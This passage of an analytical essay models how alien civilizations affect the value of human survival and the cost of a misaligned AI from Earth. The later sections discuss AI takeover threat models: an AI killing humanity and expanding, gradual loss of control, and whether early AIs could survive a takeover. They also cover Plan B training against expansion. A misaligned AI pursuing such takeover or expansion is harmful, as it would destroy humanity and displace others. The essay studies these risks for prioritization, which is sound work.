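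SIA and ADT can disagree here. They agreed in the coin example only because the linked decisions belonged to exactly the copies that SIA counts. Someone who uses SIA and cares only about what their own act causes can accept the high d and set c to zero. That option isn't open to someone who reaches the high d through ADT, who has to ask how widely decisions are linked.

Broad correlation also has an opposite effect. If decisions are linked across many civilizations, crowded universes matter more because they contain more linked decisions, and d is highest in those universes. Riché expects broad correlation to raise his 84% for this reason, but his estimate still assumes that the other civilizations expand. If broad correlation raised d to 0.95 and c were one half, the formula would give about 0.48.

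How large could c be? In *The convergent path to the stars*, Riché argues that a series of nearly winner-takes-all races, along with evolution and other filters, narrows the range of values and abilities among those who shape expanding civilizations. On Earth, he suggests, this group might be the ten most influential people in AI, or the ten thousand most influential if power is less concentrated. They might resemble their counterparts elsewhere much more than two randomly chosen members of different species would resemble each other.

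Even if other civilizations resemble ours, our choice may be weak evidence about theirs. If competition selects for leaders who expand, they may do so everywhere regardless of any argument for restraint, and if Earth stayed home, that would mainly show that Earth was an exception. The fraction c includes only civilizations that would stay home if we did and expand if we did. If nine tenths of would-be settlers would expand whatever they concluded about the risks, c could be at most 0.1, and Finnveden's 0.64 would fall no lower than about 0.58.

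## Whether others would use the resources as well

Finnveden and Riché estimate that others would eventually settle most of the galaxies in Earth's share if we did not. How much we would lose by leaving those galaxies to them depends on what they would do there. If they filled them with lives as good as those our descendants would have lived, most of the value would exist anyway. If they built something worthless, we would lose as much as if the galaxies had stayed empty. If they caused suffering on a vast scale, we would lose even more.

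The relative value of others, a, is the value they create per unit of resources, on a scale where a good civilization from Earth creates 1. It is an average over the civilizations that would take Earth's galaxies, weighted by how many each would take. The average leaves out civilizations that never leave home, however kind, and includes disasters that spread, such as misaligned AIs that expand. If a third of expanding civilizations were misaligned AIs that created nothing of value, and the rest were as good as a good civilization from Earth, a would be about 0.67.

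### How much survival adds

Finnveden combines a with the displaced fraction, d, to estimate how much Earth's civilization can expect to add to the universe:

σ × V × (u − d × a).

Here σ is the probability that Earth's civilization survives long enough to expand, V is the volume of space it would get, and u is the average value it would create per unit of volume. Each unit is worth u if Earth's civilization takes it and d × a on average if it doesn't, so survival adds u − d × a per unit.

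The table gives the value of survival as a percentage of its value if no other civilization came, assuming that Earth's civilization would be good (u = 1).

| Relative value of others (a) | Finnveden's d of 0.64 | Riché's d of 0.84 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4% | −26% |
| 1 | 36% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 68% | 58% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| −1 | 164% | 184% |

According to Finnveden, our survival is worth 36% of the usual estimate if aliens are as good as we are, and about 70% if they are half as good. If they do as much harm as we do good, it is worth 164%, because our expansion also prevents some of that harm.

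Other civilizations don't change the value of making our future better if we survive. Raising u by 0.1 adds 0.1 × σ × V, whatever d and a are. If we survive, we hold the same galaxies with or without that improvement, so using them better takes nothing more from anyone else.

Riché compares the two kinds of work in a simple model that gives humanity a 50% chance of aligning its AI. If no other civilization would use the resources, preventing extinction from nuclear and biological weapons does 56% as much good as the same effort spent on making a civilization that expands from Earth more likely to be aligned. If other civilizations would replace three quarters of the value, the figure falls to 14%.

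### The argument that others would do about as well

Riché starts from the principle of mediocrity, which implies that without information that sets humanity apart, we should expect our civilization and others to create similar value. Nobody can trace how the traits of a civilization's founders affect what their descendants do billions of years later, so he thinks humanity would have to be very unusual to justify a very different expectation for us. His speculative guess is that others would create 95% to 99% as much value per unit of resources as humanity's descendants. To be cautious, he uses 90% and multiplies it by his 84% for resources to get a replacement rate of about 75%.

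He also gives reasons to expect the leaders of expanding civilizations to be alike. He describes a series of nearly winner-takes-all races, starting with chemistry. Life based on carbon and water probably appears earlier and more often than any alternative, so it should end up with most of the space. Its planets can't vary too much, because a small planet cools quickly and loses its atmosphere, while a very large one may have gravity too strong for big animals. The first species to build a civilization on such a planet is probably social, large-brained and able to handle objects. Within that civilization, competition between states, companies and individuals rewards science and technical skill.

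Alien civilizations might also develop values like ours because they face similar problems. In any society, some members will try to benefit from joint projects without contributing, and members will sometimes need to trust others who know more than they do. Norms of fairness and honesty help with both problems. Natural selection can favor cooperation through kinship, repeated dealings or reputation, none of which requires being human. Pleasure and pain may also have evolved elsewhere for the same reasons as here, since animals that enjoy eating and avoid injury leave more descendants.

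These are better reasons to expect aliens to cooperate with each other than to expect them to care about the powerless. Reciprocity rewards fair treatment of partners who can return or withhold a favor. Humans developed strong norms against cheating each other but still built factory farms. If most beings in the far future are as powerless as farm animals, a civilization's value will depend largely on its concern for the powerless, which reciprocity doesn't explain. Riché acknowledges collecting only the arguments for similarity.

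Even if other civilizations were exactly like ours, that would not make a equal to 1, because Riché compares averages. Suppose a civilization that expands from Earth is equally likely to be good or to create nothing of value. Then u is 0.5, and if others are like us, a is also 0.5. Anyone who thinks our civilization is typical and that AI is hard to align should expect many alien civilizations to have failed to align theirs.

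### The argument that the best futures are rare

A participant in the 2025 Existential Choices symposium, an online debate about whether to prioritize survival or a better future, told Riché it seemed implausible that aliens would use resources about as well as humans. The participant argued that we have some control over what humans do, but not over aliens, so we can steer our own future toward what we judge best, and that the best futures may be enormously better than middling ones.

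The second claim comes from the hypothesis that value follows a power law, in which a few of the things people want are many orders of magnitude more valuable than the rest. For example, one human brain has enough neurons for about 430 rats, and one of these uses may be far better than the other, though it is hard to say which. Advanced technology would add many more options, such as a single mind with as many neurons as a thousand people, or computers that produce nothing but pleasure. It would be a remarkable coincidence if human brains were the best possible arrangement, yet humans are very attached to them. Descendants who kept to what humans find familiar might achieve as little as 10⁻²⁰ of the value they could have created.

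If nearly all value lies in rare outcomes, small differences between civilizations can matter a lot. Suppose a civilization from Earth has a 10% chance of reaching one of the best futures and an alien civilization has a 1% chance. The alien civilization would then create about a tenth as much value on average, even though both would do equally badly most of the time. But the power law doesn't imply that our chance is higher than theirs. Riché replied that his claim is about averages, and that we know too little to say that the averages differ.

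Aliens can presumably steer their own civilizations toward what they judge best, so our ability to steer ours doesn't settle whether they would use the resources as well as we would. Their future would be worse than ours only if they judge differently or are less able to act on their judgment. Our ability to steer does affect how much good our own efforts do, since improving Earth's future is worth the same whatever aliens do.

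The hypothesis is open to doubt. One commenter objected that rarity among possible outcomes is a poor guide to what people will achieve. Very few possible arrangements of matter are cars, but people make cars all the time because they want them and know how. The possibility of trade is another reason for doubt. In a story by MacAskill, everyone receives an equal share of the stars and can trade it. Environmentalists trade for the few systems with habitable planets, while patient utilitarians take larger numbers of distant stars, and both groups get most of what they value. Under such an arrangement, a civilization, whether alien or ours, could create a lot of value even if only a small minority of its members wanted the right things.

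### Soares on aliens, humans and misaligned AI

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares ranks how much value different minds would create with the same galaxies. Humans with aligned superintelligence come first, followed by humans who never build superintelligence, then a typical alien species acting on what it would want after careful reflection, and finally a misaligned AI. He has a vague intuition that value falls by a large factor at each step. He still expects a galaxy in alien hands to be much better than an empty one, which implies that *a* is above 0 but possibly far below 1.

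Soares ranks aliens above misaligned AI because they evolved under pressures that partly resemble ours. He suggests that humans came to care about strangers because their ancestors depended on people outside the family, couldn't calculate the exact advantage of every kind act, and developed too quickly for natural selection to remove the excess kindness. Some alien species may have a similar history. An AI trained to perform tasks would not have that history, and Soares expects a misaligned one to fill space with something simple and repetitive.

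Soares doubts that most aliens are conscious. His odds are 1 to 2 or 1 to 3 that many advanced species are conscious rather than few, and he puts the chance that his model contains a huge mistake at about one in four. To show that power doesn't require experience, he imagines a time machine that tries a random series of actions and resets the world unless a chosen outcome occurs. It could bring about almost anything without thinking or feeling. If only conscious experience matters, and 30% of the aliens who took our galaxies were conscious and otherwise as good as us, a would be 0.3. With Finnveden's value for d, our survival would then be worth 81% of the usual estimate. Soares thinks unconscious aliens with rich cultures might have value too.

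Soares ranks aliens below unassisted humans, but he assumes that the humans also settle the stars. His ranking doesn't imply that people confined to one solar system would create more value than aliens spread over millions of galaxies. Finnveden estimates that others would settle 320 million galaxies. Even if *a* were only one millionth, those galaxies would hold as much value as 320 galaxies used well.

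Soares also gives 4 to 1 odds that aliens, or an AI they built, would eventually overpower a humanity that had given up superintelligence. What happened to the solar system would then also depend on their values. He calls his numbers off-the-cuff and unstable, and humanity is the only technological species anyone can reason from.

### Whether competition favors indifference

The civilizations that end up with most of the galaxies may not be typical of the species that evolve. Jim Buhler argues that some values make expansion easier than others, so all else equal, those values should be overrepresented among the civilizations that expand most. Concern for suffering could be a disadvantage, because agents who try not to cause it have fewer ways to expand than those who don't care.

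Buhler illustrates the selection with two groups inside one civilization. The "pure grabbers" want only to take space, while the "safe grabbers" also want to expand safely. If they compete, he expects the pure grabbers to win, as he would expect a company that works only on making AI more capable to beat one that works on making it safe. The safe grabbers could instead join the pure grabbers' project and try to change it from inside. But they would slow it down and gradually lose their place in it, and the safe grabbers who remained would be those who didn't push very hard for change.

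A small disadvantage matters more when competitors start from the same place. If two groups leave the same planet at the same time and one travels 1% faster, it reaches every galaxy first. If they leave at the same time from distant planets, the faster one covers only 50.25% of the distance between them before they meet. So selection could be severe within a civilization but very weak between civilizations.

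Buhler accepts that this kind of selection is fairly weak on Earth today, which he attributes to humans not having started settling space. Even once settlement begins, a civilization could avoid an internal race if one government or AI controlled its expansion. Caring about suffering also needn't slow settlers down much. They could travel as fast as possible and decide how to use the galaxies once they had them, so they would lose time only if rapid expansion itself required suffering.

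The argument also applies to our own descendants, as Buhler recognizes. With Finnveden's d, if selection lowers u and a equally, our survival is still worth 36% of the usual estimate, although that estimate is smaller. Buhler's argument gives a reason to expect aliens to be worse than us only if we are more likely than they are to escape the selection.

People who give most weight to preventing suffering may consider both our expansion and that of aliens bad. *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik 2011) argues that settling space would probably increase total suffering even if human values guided it. With u and a both at −1 and d at 0.64, Finnveden's formula gives −0.36 for each unit of space, so our survival does harm, but much less than it would if nobody else settled that space. If aliens caused more than about 1.6 times as much harm as we would, our expansion would reduce total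 harm. Finnveden puts this threshold at 1.4, which corresponds to a d of about 0.7.

Tomasik recommends a compromise in which people concerned about suffering let others pursue space settlement in return for stronger safeguards. He would rather they worked to make an intergalactic future more humane than to make it more likely. In Finnveden's formula, the value of making that future more humane doesn't depend on *a*.

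Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that settlement by aliens may be worse than settlement by our descendants. But one of their arguments for optimism about our descendants would also apply to aliens. Powerful agents will probably pursue some things that we value and others that we are neutral about, and they are very unlikely to value exactly what we consider bad. If so, their deliberate choices should do more good than harm, which would put a above 0.

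Side effects could still make it negative. Farmers, for example, cage chickens without wanting them to suffer. Brauner and Grosse-Holz model a future in which humans settle space much as they live now, together with farmed and wild animals. Total welfare in their model is positive if each creature is weighted by its number of neurons, but negative if it is weighted by the square root of that number. If the sign depends on this choice even for the one civilization we know, nobody should be very confident about the sign of a.

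### Pessimism about humanity

Someone who thinks humanity is unusually bad at aligning AI, or has unusually troubling values, should expect other civilizations to do better than us. Riché notes that on this view, if we didn't expand, they might create more value than we would have.

Soares is pessimistic about humanity's chances of aligning AI but guesses that only a third of technologically advanced species destroy themselves with misaligned AI. Some may be smarter or better coordinated than humans when they reach our level of technology. A species with a hive mind, for example, might not need to rush.

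Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of success, aliens have a two-thirds chance, and failures are worth nothing. Aliens would then create more value than us on average if a successful alien civilization was worth more than 15% of a successful human one. Someone could accept Soares's ranking and still expect aliens to create more value, as long as the drop in value from humans to aliens wasn't too steep.

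For a to exceed 1, aliens would have to do better on average than even a good civilization from Earth. Pessimism about our chances would not be enough to support this, since the comparison assumes that we succeed. If a were above about 1.6, Finnveden's d would imply that even our success made the universe worse, because we would take space from civilizations that would have used it better.

### What happens when civilizations meet

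Finnveden's formula treats a as fixed, but contact with us might change how others live. Hanson argues in *What Is At Stake?* that our choices affect two things, the lives of our descendants before they meet aliens and our influence on the mix of civilizations after that. He thinks the universe will be full of creatures who choose to live whether or not we survive, so what matters after contact is whether we improve the mix. To do that, we would need to offer something worth copying and persuade or force others to copy it.

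This influence could be worth a lot even if it were slight. In Finnveden's main estimate, Earth gets 5% of the reachable universe. If contact with us raised the value created with the other 95% by 1% of what a good civilization would create with it, the gain would be about a fifth of what a good civilization would create with Earth's share. Influence could just as easily make others worse, though, and the expansion of space would eventually cut off contact with most of them.

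Contact could also lead to trade or war. Finnveden gives the example of a civilization that experiments on minds without regard for their suffering, which a neighbor could pay to use something like an anesthetic. Soares expects spacefaring civilizations to trade because they will probably have equally advanced technology, and none will be able to destroy another using few resources. Others think civilizations might attack first for fear that their neighbors will. Anders Sandberg suggests that defenders might be able to destroy everything of value before an invader could take it, which would remove the reason to attack.

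If wars between civilizations are terrible whoever fights them, our expansion has another downside. Finnveden calculates that about 1.7% of the reachable universe would be contested only because of us, because only one civilization would reach it without us. That is about a third as much space as we would reach first.

Soares thinks a future in which humans meet aliens would probably be better than one in which they are alone, even though humans would control less space. For anyone who values variety, a second civilization also adds something that more of the first would not. The formula omits both benefits because it adds up only what each civilization creates separately. A civilization that stayed home would give up most of its chance to contribute to either.

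### How much depends on moral realism

Moral realism is the view that some things are good or bad independently of what anyone thinks. If it is true, aliens might discover the same moral facts as we do, which could make *a* high.

The symposium participant who defended the power law argues that moral realism doesn't guarantee that aliens would discover the moral facts. If those facts exist apart from the physical world and have no effect on it, nothing leads a civilization to them. If we perceive them through something like empathy, species without empathy may never notice them. And if correct reasoning leads to them, it may do so only for minds that start with the right concepts. In each case, aliens could know far more than we do about everything else and still be wrong about what matters.

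If moral realism is false, humans have a clearer advantage. Finnveden points out that if "good" means good by our standards, humans are more likely than aliens to share those standards. Soares wants a future in which many kinds of minds flourish, but he similarly argues that this wish is a human value with many detailed parts, which another species is unlikely to match by chance.

The size of this advantage depends on whose standards we use. It is large for someone whose values are common among humans and rare elsewhere. It could be small for a classical utilitarian, who wants as much total happiness as possible, because most humans don't share that goal either. Riché assumes classical utilitarianism when he works out the implications of similarity, so rejecting realism weakens his argument only a little. It weakens the argument more if people apply his 90% to a standard that includes human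 art, friendship or traditions.

The arguments about suffering mostly don't depend on moral realism. Buhler predicts which agents will win a race, and that prediction could be right whether or not suffering is objectively bad. If selection is strong enough, a civilization could discover a moral truth and then lose its territory to others who ignored that truth.

### What evidence could help

In *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value*, Buhler argues that predicting alien values is no harder than modeling how aliens spread, and says he knows of nobody working on such predictions. A commenter replied that a future superintelligence would be much better at making them than we are. That is a good reason to wait if the predictions are for deciding how to treat aliens when we meet them, but it doesn't help a civilization that is deciding whether to build superintelligence at all.

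Some of the evidence is on Earth. If concern for unrelated animals evolved independently in several lineages here, it would be more likely to evolve elsewhere. With a well-supported theory of consciousness, we might learn whether experience usually comes with intelligence or is, as Soares suspects, an accident of human evolution. Historians could examine whether societies that restrained cruelty tended to lose territory to those that did not, though expansion on Earth may be a poor guide to expansion between galaxies.

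If people from very different cultures came to agree about how to use distant galaxies after long reflection, that would also make agreement with aliens more likely, although all humans share a biology that aliens don't. Lasting disagreement among humans would be stronger evidence against it, because people with such similar minds would have failed to agree under better conditions than we could expect between species. It would also lower our confidence in u, since we wouldn't know which human values would guide the civilization that spread from Earth.

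## What a misaligned AI from Earth would take from others

Suppose a disease kills everyone on Earth, and nothing from Earth ever leaves the solar system. Other civilizations would still settle the galaxies they could reach. Each unit of resources in Earth's share would then yield d × a on average, the displaced fraction times the relative value of others. Now suppose a misaligned AI kills everyone and then spreads. It reaches the same galaxies first and keeps them, and each unit yields m, the value under misaligned AI. Compared with extinction alone, the AI makes the universe worse by

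d × a − m

for each unit of Earth's share. Others lose d × a, and m is whatever the AI makes of the same resources.

If others are as good as a good civilization from Earth and the AI creates nothing of value, the loss is 0.64 per unit with Finnveden's d of 0.64. The AI would take the galaxies in Earth's share that others would have settled, about 320 million of them. If nobody else would ever have come, d is 0 and the AI takes nothing from anyone, so an AI that creates nothing of value is exactly as bad as extinction.

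People disagree about m. Riché notes that Ryan Greenblatt and Paul Christiano have argued that misaligned AI might create something of value, while Wei Dai and Daniel Kokotajlo have suggested that it might do harm. Soares expects it to create almost nothing of value. He is about 90% confident that if people built hundreds of unrelated superintelligent AIs at random, fewer than one in a hundred would be conscious.

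### How far the damage would reach

Soares believes that a misaligned AI would by default leave a "valueless wasteland," but he doesn't expect it to take the whole reachable universe. He thinks the nearest aliens are probably more than 100 million light years away, and that any who evolved a billion years before us are probably more than a billion light years away, because otherwise they would already be here. He roughly estimates that humanity stands to lose a sphere around Earth with a radius of about 250 million light years.

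On this view, the wasteland would end where the AI met civilizations with superintelligence of their own. Soares expects all of them to be equally advanced by then, so the others could defend their borders.

At Ord's density of galaxies, a sphere of that size contains about 70,000, compared with 500 million in Finnveden's average. Soares's figure is an informal guess, while Finnveden's average includes universes where Earth has hardly any competition. The difference affects how much is at stake in total but not how the AI compares with extinction, because both losses are proportional to Earth's share.

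Soares also writes that if the nearest aliens were 500 million light years away, our extinction would waste all the stellar fuel within that distance. This seems to overstate the waste. Aliens traveling at close to light speed could reach us in a little over half a billion years, and a star like the Sun burns for about 10 billion, so most of the fuel would still be there when they arrived. In a universe that crowded, d is close to 1, so nearly everything a misaligned AI took would otherwise have gone to someone else.

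Soares still warns against destroying ourselves in the hope that aliens will settle our part of the universe.

### Which risks matter more

The Effective Altruism Forum post *Alien colonization of Earth's impact the the relative importance of reducing different existential risks* uses this difference to compare risks. Its example has one advanced civilization for every 100 galaxies, each able to reach its own 100 and those of its neighbors. If engineered diseases or nanotechnology wiped us out, a neighbor could settle our galaxies and do something valuable with them, but a rogue AI that wiped us out would probably take those galaxies and keep the neighbors out. The post concludes that people should shift effort toward preventing the disasters that would shut other civilizations out.

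One reply put a number on this. A good civilization creates 1 per unit, so extinction loses 1 − d × a and an expanding AI loses 1 − m. Preventing the AI is therefore worth

(1 − m) / (1 − d × a)

times as much as preventing extinction. The commenter rounded Finnveden's d to 0.7 and assumed that aliens are as good as humans and the AI is worthless, which gives a ratio of about three. The table uses 0.64.

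| Relative value of others (a) | m = 0.5 | m = 0 | m = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| −1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The ratio is below 1, making the AI the lesser disaster, whenever m is greater than d × a. For example, if other civilizations would do harm, a worthless AI keeps them out of galaxies they would have made worse.

The ratio also depends on whether copies of us count. Someone who counts only what our own civilization causes might put d at 1% or less, based on Riché's calculation with Finnveden's input. If a is 1 and m is 0, preventing the AI is worth only about 1% more than preventing extinction.

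Another forum post, *questioning the value of extinction risk reduction*, argues more generally that the value of preventing human extinction depends on how we would go extinct. For example, a misaligned AI that controlled the planet would also prevent another species on Earth from replacing us, whereas a disease that killed only humans would not.

In the series that begins with *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, Riché also models work, sometimes called Plan B, that aims to make an AI less likely to expand if it turns out misaligned. This work achieves nothing if nobody else would use the galaxies and the AI would create nothing of value with them. If others would replace three quarters of the value, and humanity has a 50% chance of aligning its AI, Plan B does 56% as much good as the same effort spent on making a civilization that expands from Earth more likely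 to be aligned. Under the same assumptions, preventing nuclear and biological extinction does 14% as much good as that alignment effort.

With only a 1% chance of alignment, the figures fall to 19% and 6%. Riché ties the value of other civilizations to the average value of one from Earth, so a lower chance that our AI is aligned also lowers the estimated value of other civilizations. Someone who thinks humanity is unusually bad at alignment should give Plan B more weight than these figures suggest.

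These comparisons could affect how people spend money. By Riché's count, 4.0% of the 2024 grants from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the effective altruism community, went to biosecurity and pandemics, and 18.4% went to risks from advanced AI. But the comparisons cover only the distant future. Preventing a pandemic also saves people alive now, and the prospect of aliens settling other galaxies does not reduce that benefit.

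Another commenter on the forum post thought the argument might hold even if alien values were nothing like ours, because of evidential cooperation in large worlds. This is the idea that if distant agents reason as we do, our consideration for their values is evidence that they will show consideration for ours. Protecting their galaxies from our AI would then make it more likely that civilizations elsewhere protect galaxies for people who share our values. The same kind of link between decisions could lower d, so anyone who relies on it here also has to allow for it when estimating d.

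### Whether the AI would expand

The expansion chance, s, is the probability that a catastrophe, if it happens, leaves behind something that expands from Earth. An AI that destroyed us but never expanded would take nothing from other civilizations, so the average loss to them is s × d × a per unit.

The usual reason to expect a high s is that matter and energy are useful for almost any goal. An AI that wants to calculate digits of pi can calculate more of them with more galaxies. According to the forum post, an agent able to take over the world by itself could probably settle other galaxies too.

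One reply questioned this certainty. The commenter agreed that a single superintelligent agent with misaligned goals would be a serious obstacle to aliens, but pointed out that AI could cause a catastrophe in other ways, such as the gradual loss of human control over many AI systems that Christiano has described. Nobody has built this technology, and the commenter thought general arguments about useful resources were too weak to justify more than 90% confidence in any particular feature of the aftermath. However, AI might still leave Earth after a gradual catastrophe, since only one of many competing systems would have to do so.

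Riché uses an illustrative s of 0.5 for misaligned AI and gives several reasons why s might be well below 1. Destroying humanity is easier than destroying humanity and surviving. Intellectual work may be automated before physical work, so an early AI might be able to kill everyone while it still depends on human workers to run its power stations. Developers will often train AI systems not to care about their own survival or the distant future, and that training might partly succeed even in a system that turned against them. Finally, wars between AI systems might last seconds or less, too short for the long calculations that made those systems capable.

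If early AIs are the least likely to survive a takeover, keeping a weak misaligned AI under control might prevent a catastrophe that would have stayed on Earth, only for a stronger AI to cause one that spreads. Riché thinks this is unlikely to make such safety work harmful overall. Controlling early systems can also give people time to solve alignment, which would prevent both catastrophes.

Plan B is meant to lower s directly. Riché suggests always training AI toward the values we would want it to have if alignment failed, such as a lack of interest in expansion. If alignment succeeded, the AI would accept correction, and people could give it the goals they really wanted.

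An AI that did expand would probably travel about as fast as anyone else, if all advanced civilizations reach similar technological limits. A slower AI would leave more for others. If it traveled at half the speed of a neighbor that started at the same time, it would cover a third of the distance between them instead of half. If the same happened in every direction, it would get roughly 30% of the volume it would have held at equal speed.

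A late start would matter much less. If the nearest aliens were 500 million light years away, an AI that spent a million years rebuilding industry after its takeover would lose less than 1% of its territory.

A commenter also noted that we see no AI from elsewhere spreading through space, and took this as slight evidence that ours won't spread either. But the lack of visible expansion is equally strong evidence against civilizations spreading with their AI under control. It is a reason to doubt that anything spreads through space, but it doesn't make a misaligned AI less likely to spread than a good civilization.

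### Whether the others are misaligned too

A misaligned AI from Earth would do little damage if the civilizations it displaced were misaligned AIs themselves. Cook's model for the Center on Long-Term Risk allows for this, and Cook presumes that AI systems will control most expanding civilizations, whether or not their makers intended it.

Let r be the fraction of the displaced territory that misaligned AIs would hold, and suppose they create m per unit, as ours does. If the other civilizations create g per unit, then

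a = (1 − r) × g + r × m.

If g is 1, m is 0 and d is 0.64, an AI from Earth takes 0.64 per unit from others when r is 0, 0.32 when r is one half, and nothing when r is 1. If r is 1 and m isn't 0, our AI makes a difference only in space that would otherwise have stayed empty. Filling that space does good if m is positive and harm if m is negative.

Soares says he has little argument for his guess that only a third of advanced species destroy themselves with misaligned AI. He bases it on a general sense that the alignment problem is "hard but not that hard," and on every species' strong interest in solving it. He would be inclined to guess lower if humanity, the only example we can observe, did not seem so determined to destroy itself.

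Another of his guesses gives a similar fraction. He gives an 80% chance that others would overpower a humanity without superintelligence, made up of 50% for evolved aliens and 30% for misaligned AIs that aliens had built. Misaligned AIs would then account for three eighths of that chance. An r of one third would reduce the loss from 0.64 to 0.43, and an r of three eighths would reduce it to 0.40.

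But r counts only the misaligned AIs that expand. If a third of species fail, half of their AIs expand, and every successful species expands, then only one in five expanding civilizations is a misaligned AI, and the loss is 0.51. On these assumptions, if misaligned AIs are less likely to expand, each one is less likely to take anything from others, but the neighbors it might displace are worth more on average because fewer of them are misaligned AIs.

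### Leaving the galaxies to strangers

In the Existential Choices symposium, a participant asked Riché whether building a misaligned AI and releasing it was fairly similar to letting other civilizations take over. In both cases, people on Earth would leave the galaxies to minds whose values they had not chosen.

The two are equally good in a crowded universe only if a equals m. When d is below 1, the AI would also fill some space that aliens would not, so the comparison is between m and d × a. If d were 0.64, an AI that created 0.7 per unit would be better than leaving the galaxies to aliens who created 1 per unit.

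Soares ranks aliens well above misaligned AI but admits that he could easily be wrong. Aliens could even be worse because of the overlap he expects between their values and ours. A species that shares our concern with pleasure and pain could build something wonderful or be cruel, while an AI with no interest in minds would probably do neither. He expects the good cases to outweigh the bad ones.

Soares thinks developers would get almost no closer to an AI as good as a typical alien by evolving it instead of training it in the usual way. Rewarding AI systems for multiplying inside an artificial environment would copy only a small part of what shaped living things, and the systems' architectures would still be very different from those of brains. An AI produced that way could be just as dangerous to its makers and no more valuable to anyone else.

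### If whoever arrives first can't keep the space

So far, whoever reaches a galaxy first has kept it. Cook drops this assumption in a simple model of war. With probability p, every civilization uses its own territory in peace. Otherwise all of them fight over the whole region within reach, and each has a chance of winning proportional to its volume. The winner gets everything it could have reached with nobody else around, and the others lose everything. If E is the territory Earth's civilization would hold in peace, T the territory of all civilizations together and M the most that Earth's could have reached alone, it ends up with

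p × E + (1 − p) × (E / T) × M

on average. Cook built the model to find out which universes should count most in a total utilitarian's decisions. War wastes resources, so the prospect of it makes universes with no neighbors more important. But the probability of war has to be very high before a total utilitarian should act as if there were no neighbors at all.

In the same model, war could increase the damage that a misaligned AI does to others. Suppose the AI holds 5% of the reachable universe and others hold 95%, and that without the AI they would have held 98.2%, as in Finnveden's average. In peace, others lose 3.2% of the reachable universe because of the AI. If its arrival instead starts a war, with everyone else on one side, suppose the AI has a 5% chance of winning. If it wins, others lose all 98.2%. If they win, they recover everything they would have had without the AI. On average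 they lose 4.9%, about 50% more than in peace.

This leaves out the destruction caused by war, which could matter far more. If fighting destroyed a tenth of what others held whenever they won, their average loss would rise by about 9 percentage points, nearly three times what the AI takes in peace.

One measure of the extra fighting a misaligned AI from Earth would cause is the share of the reachable universe that would be contested only because of us, which Finnveden estimates at 1.7%. That is roughly 170 million galaxies if civilizations expand at 80% of light speed. The AI could also attack the 95% that others reach first, or lose its own territory to a stronger neighbor. If attack is easier than defense, the AI could do much more or much less damage than you would expect from its own share.

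Soares expects civilizations to trade instead of fight because of their technology, not their kindness, so his reasoning should also apply to a misaligned AI. He guesses that many aliens would trade with us grudgingly and would kill us if we were weaker.

Cook considers vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread at light speed and destroy everything in its path. A civilization might trigger it by accident, or on purpose to deny territory to an enemy. In one version of the model, bubbles of decay eventually consume about half of the universe even if only one civilization in a thousand triggers one. This is highly speculative, but it shows that a disaster can be worse for others than a misaligned AI. A bubble from Earth would destroy every galaxy it could reach, out to 16.5 billion light years, including those held by other civilizations.

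Cook suggests that people who care about the far future could try to make AI less likely to fight other civilizations, since some of its values and commitments may become permanent. This would be worth doing even for an AI that served humans faithfully. A commenter asked Riché whether alignment should cover more than human values, because it would be important not to create an AI hostile to aliens. Riché agreed that his conclusions are stronger under the broader definition.

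### What trade could recover

Cook also models trade, in which a civilization spends one unit of resources to get another to do x units of good by the first civilization's standards. The chance that a randomly chosen trade returns more than x is e^(−kx), where a higher k means poorer opportunities. With k at 1, trades with 37% of the territory held by others return more than the civilization could achieve by itself, and 14% return more than twice as much. With k at 0.1, the figures are 90% and 82%. Cook chose these values to illustrate the effect and has no evidence for any particular k. If trade is very profitable, even an average utilitarian should act as if there are many other civilizations.

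Trade would reduce the harm from a misaligned AI, but others probably wouldn't get the galaxies back. An AI whose only goal is to turn as much matter as possible into identical objects will trade away a galaxy only for at least as much matter elsewhere, which leaves others with no more to work with than before. They could gain more from concessions that require little of the AI, such as sparing a few inhabited planets or running its calculations without creating minds that suffer.

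Such deals would work only with neighbors close enough to communicate with the AI before cosmic expansion separated them. The deals could also invite extortion. If neighbors would give up resources to prevent suffering, an AI that had no interest in causing it might threaten to do so to get those resources. A civilization that feared this might refuse all such deals, and would then lose even the concessions the AI could easily make.

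## How aliens move the break-even probability

If nearby alien civilizations would do good, staying home loses less value and a misaligned AI that spreads does more damage. Both effects lower p\*, the break-even probability of catastrophe. If the aliens would do harm, both effects reverse.

In an empty universe, the break-even probability p\* is (1 − h)/(1 − m), which equals 0.999999 if staying home is worth one millionth of success and a misaligned AI creates nothing of value. The formula below adds alien civilizations. It was derived for this report with simple arithmetic and is not a published result.

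### The full formula

Consider one unit of Earth's share, the space that settlers from Earth would reach first.

- If Earth stays home, it keeps its home value h. Others settle a fraction d of the space and create a per unit there, so the total is h + da.
- If Earth develops the technology and succeeds, the total is 1.
- If there is a catastrophe, something spreads from Earth with probability s and creates m. Otherwise nothing leaves, and others again create da. The average is sm + (1 − s)da.

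Going ahead and staying home are equal when

(1 − p) + p × [sm + (1 − s)da] = h + da,

which gives

p\* = (1 − h − da) / (1 − sm − (1 − s)da).

With d at 0 and s at 1, this is the old formula again.

Compared with staying home, a successful gamble adds 1 − h − da. A failed one loses h + s(da − m), which is the home value plus, if the catastrophe spreads, the value others would have created in the space minus the value the AI creates there. The break-even probability is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. If d is 0.64, a is 0.5, m is 0, s is 0.5 and h is negligible, success adds 0.68 and failure loses 0.16, so p\* is 0.68/0.84, or about 0.81.

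As before, no risk is too high when p\* is above 1. With h negligible, this happens whenever m is greater than da, for example if a misaligned AI creates nothing and the neighbors it displaces would have done harm. When p\* is below 0, staying home is better at any risk, because even success is worse than staying home. That requires others to be better than a good civilization from Earth, with a above about 1.56 if d is 0.64.

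The formula can mislead when a is that high. If even a catastrophe that leaves the space to others is worth more than our success, the numerator and denominator are both negative, and p\* can exceed 1 although staying home is better at every p. Checking first whether success adds anything avoids this mistake.

### Catastrophes that leave the galaxies free

If a catastrophe never leaves behind anything that expands, s is 0 and the formula becomes

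p\* = 1 − h/(1 − da).

Others then settle the same space whether Earth stays home or destroys itself. All that failure costs is the home value.

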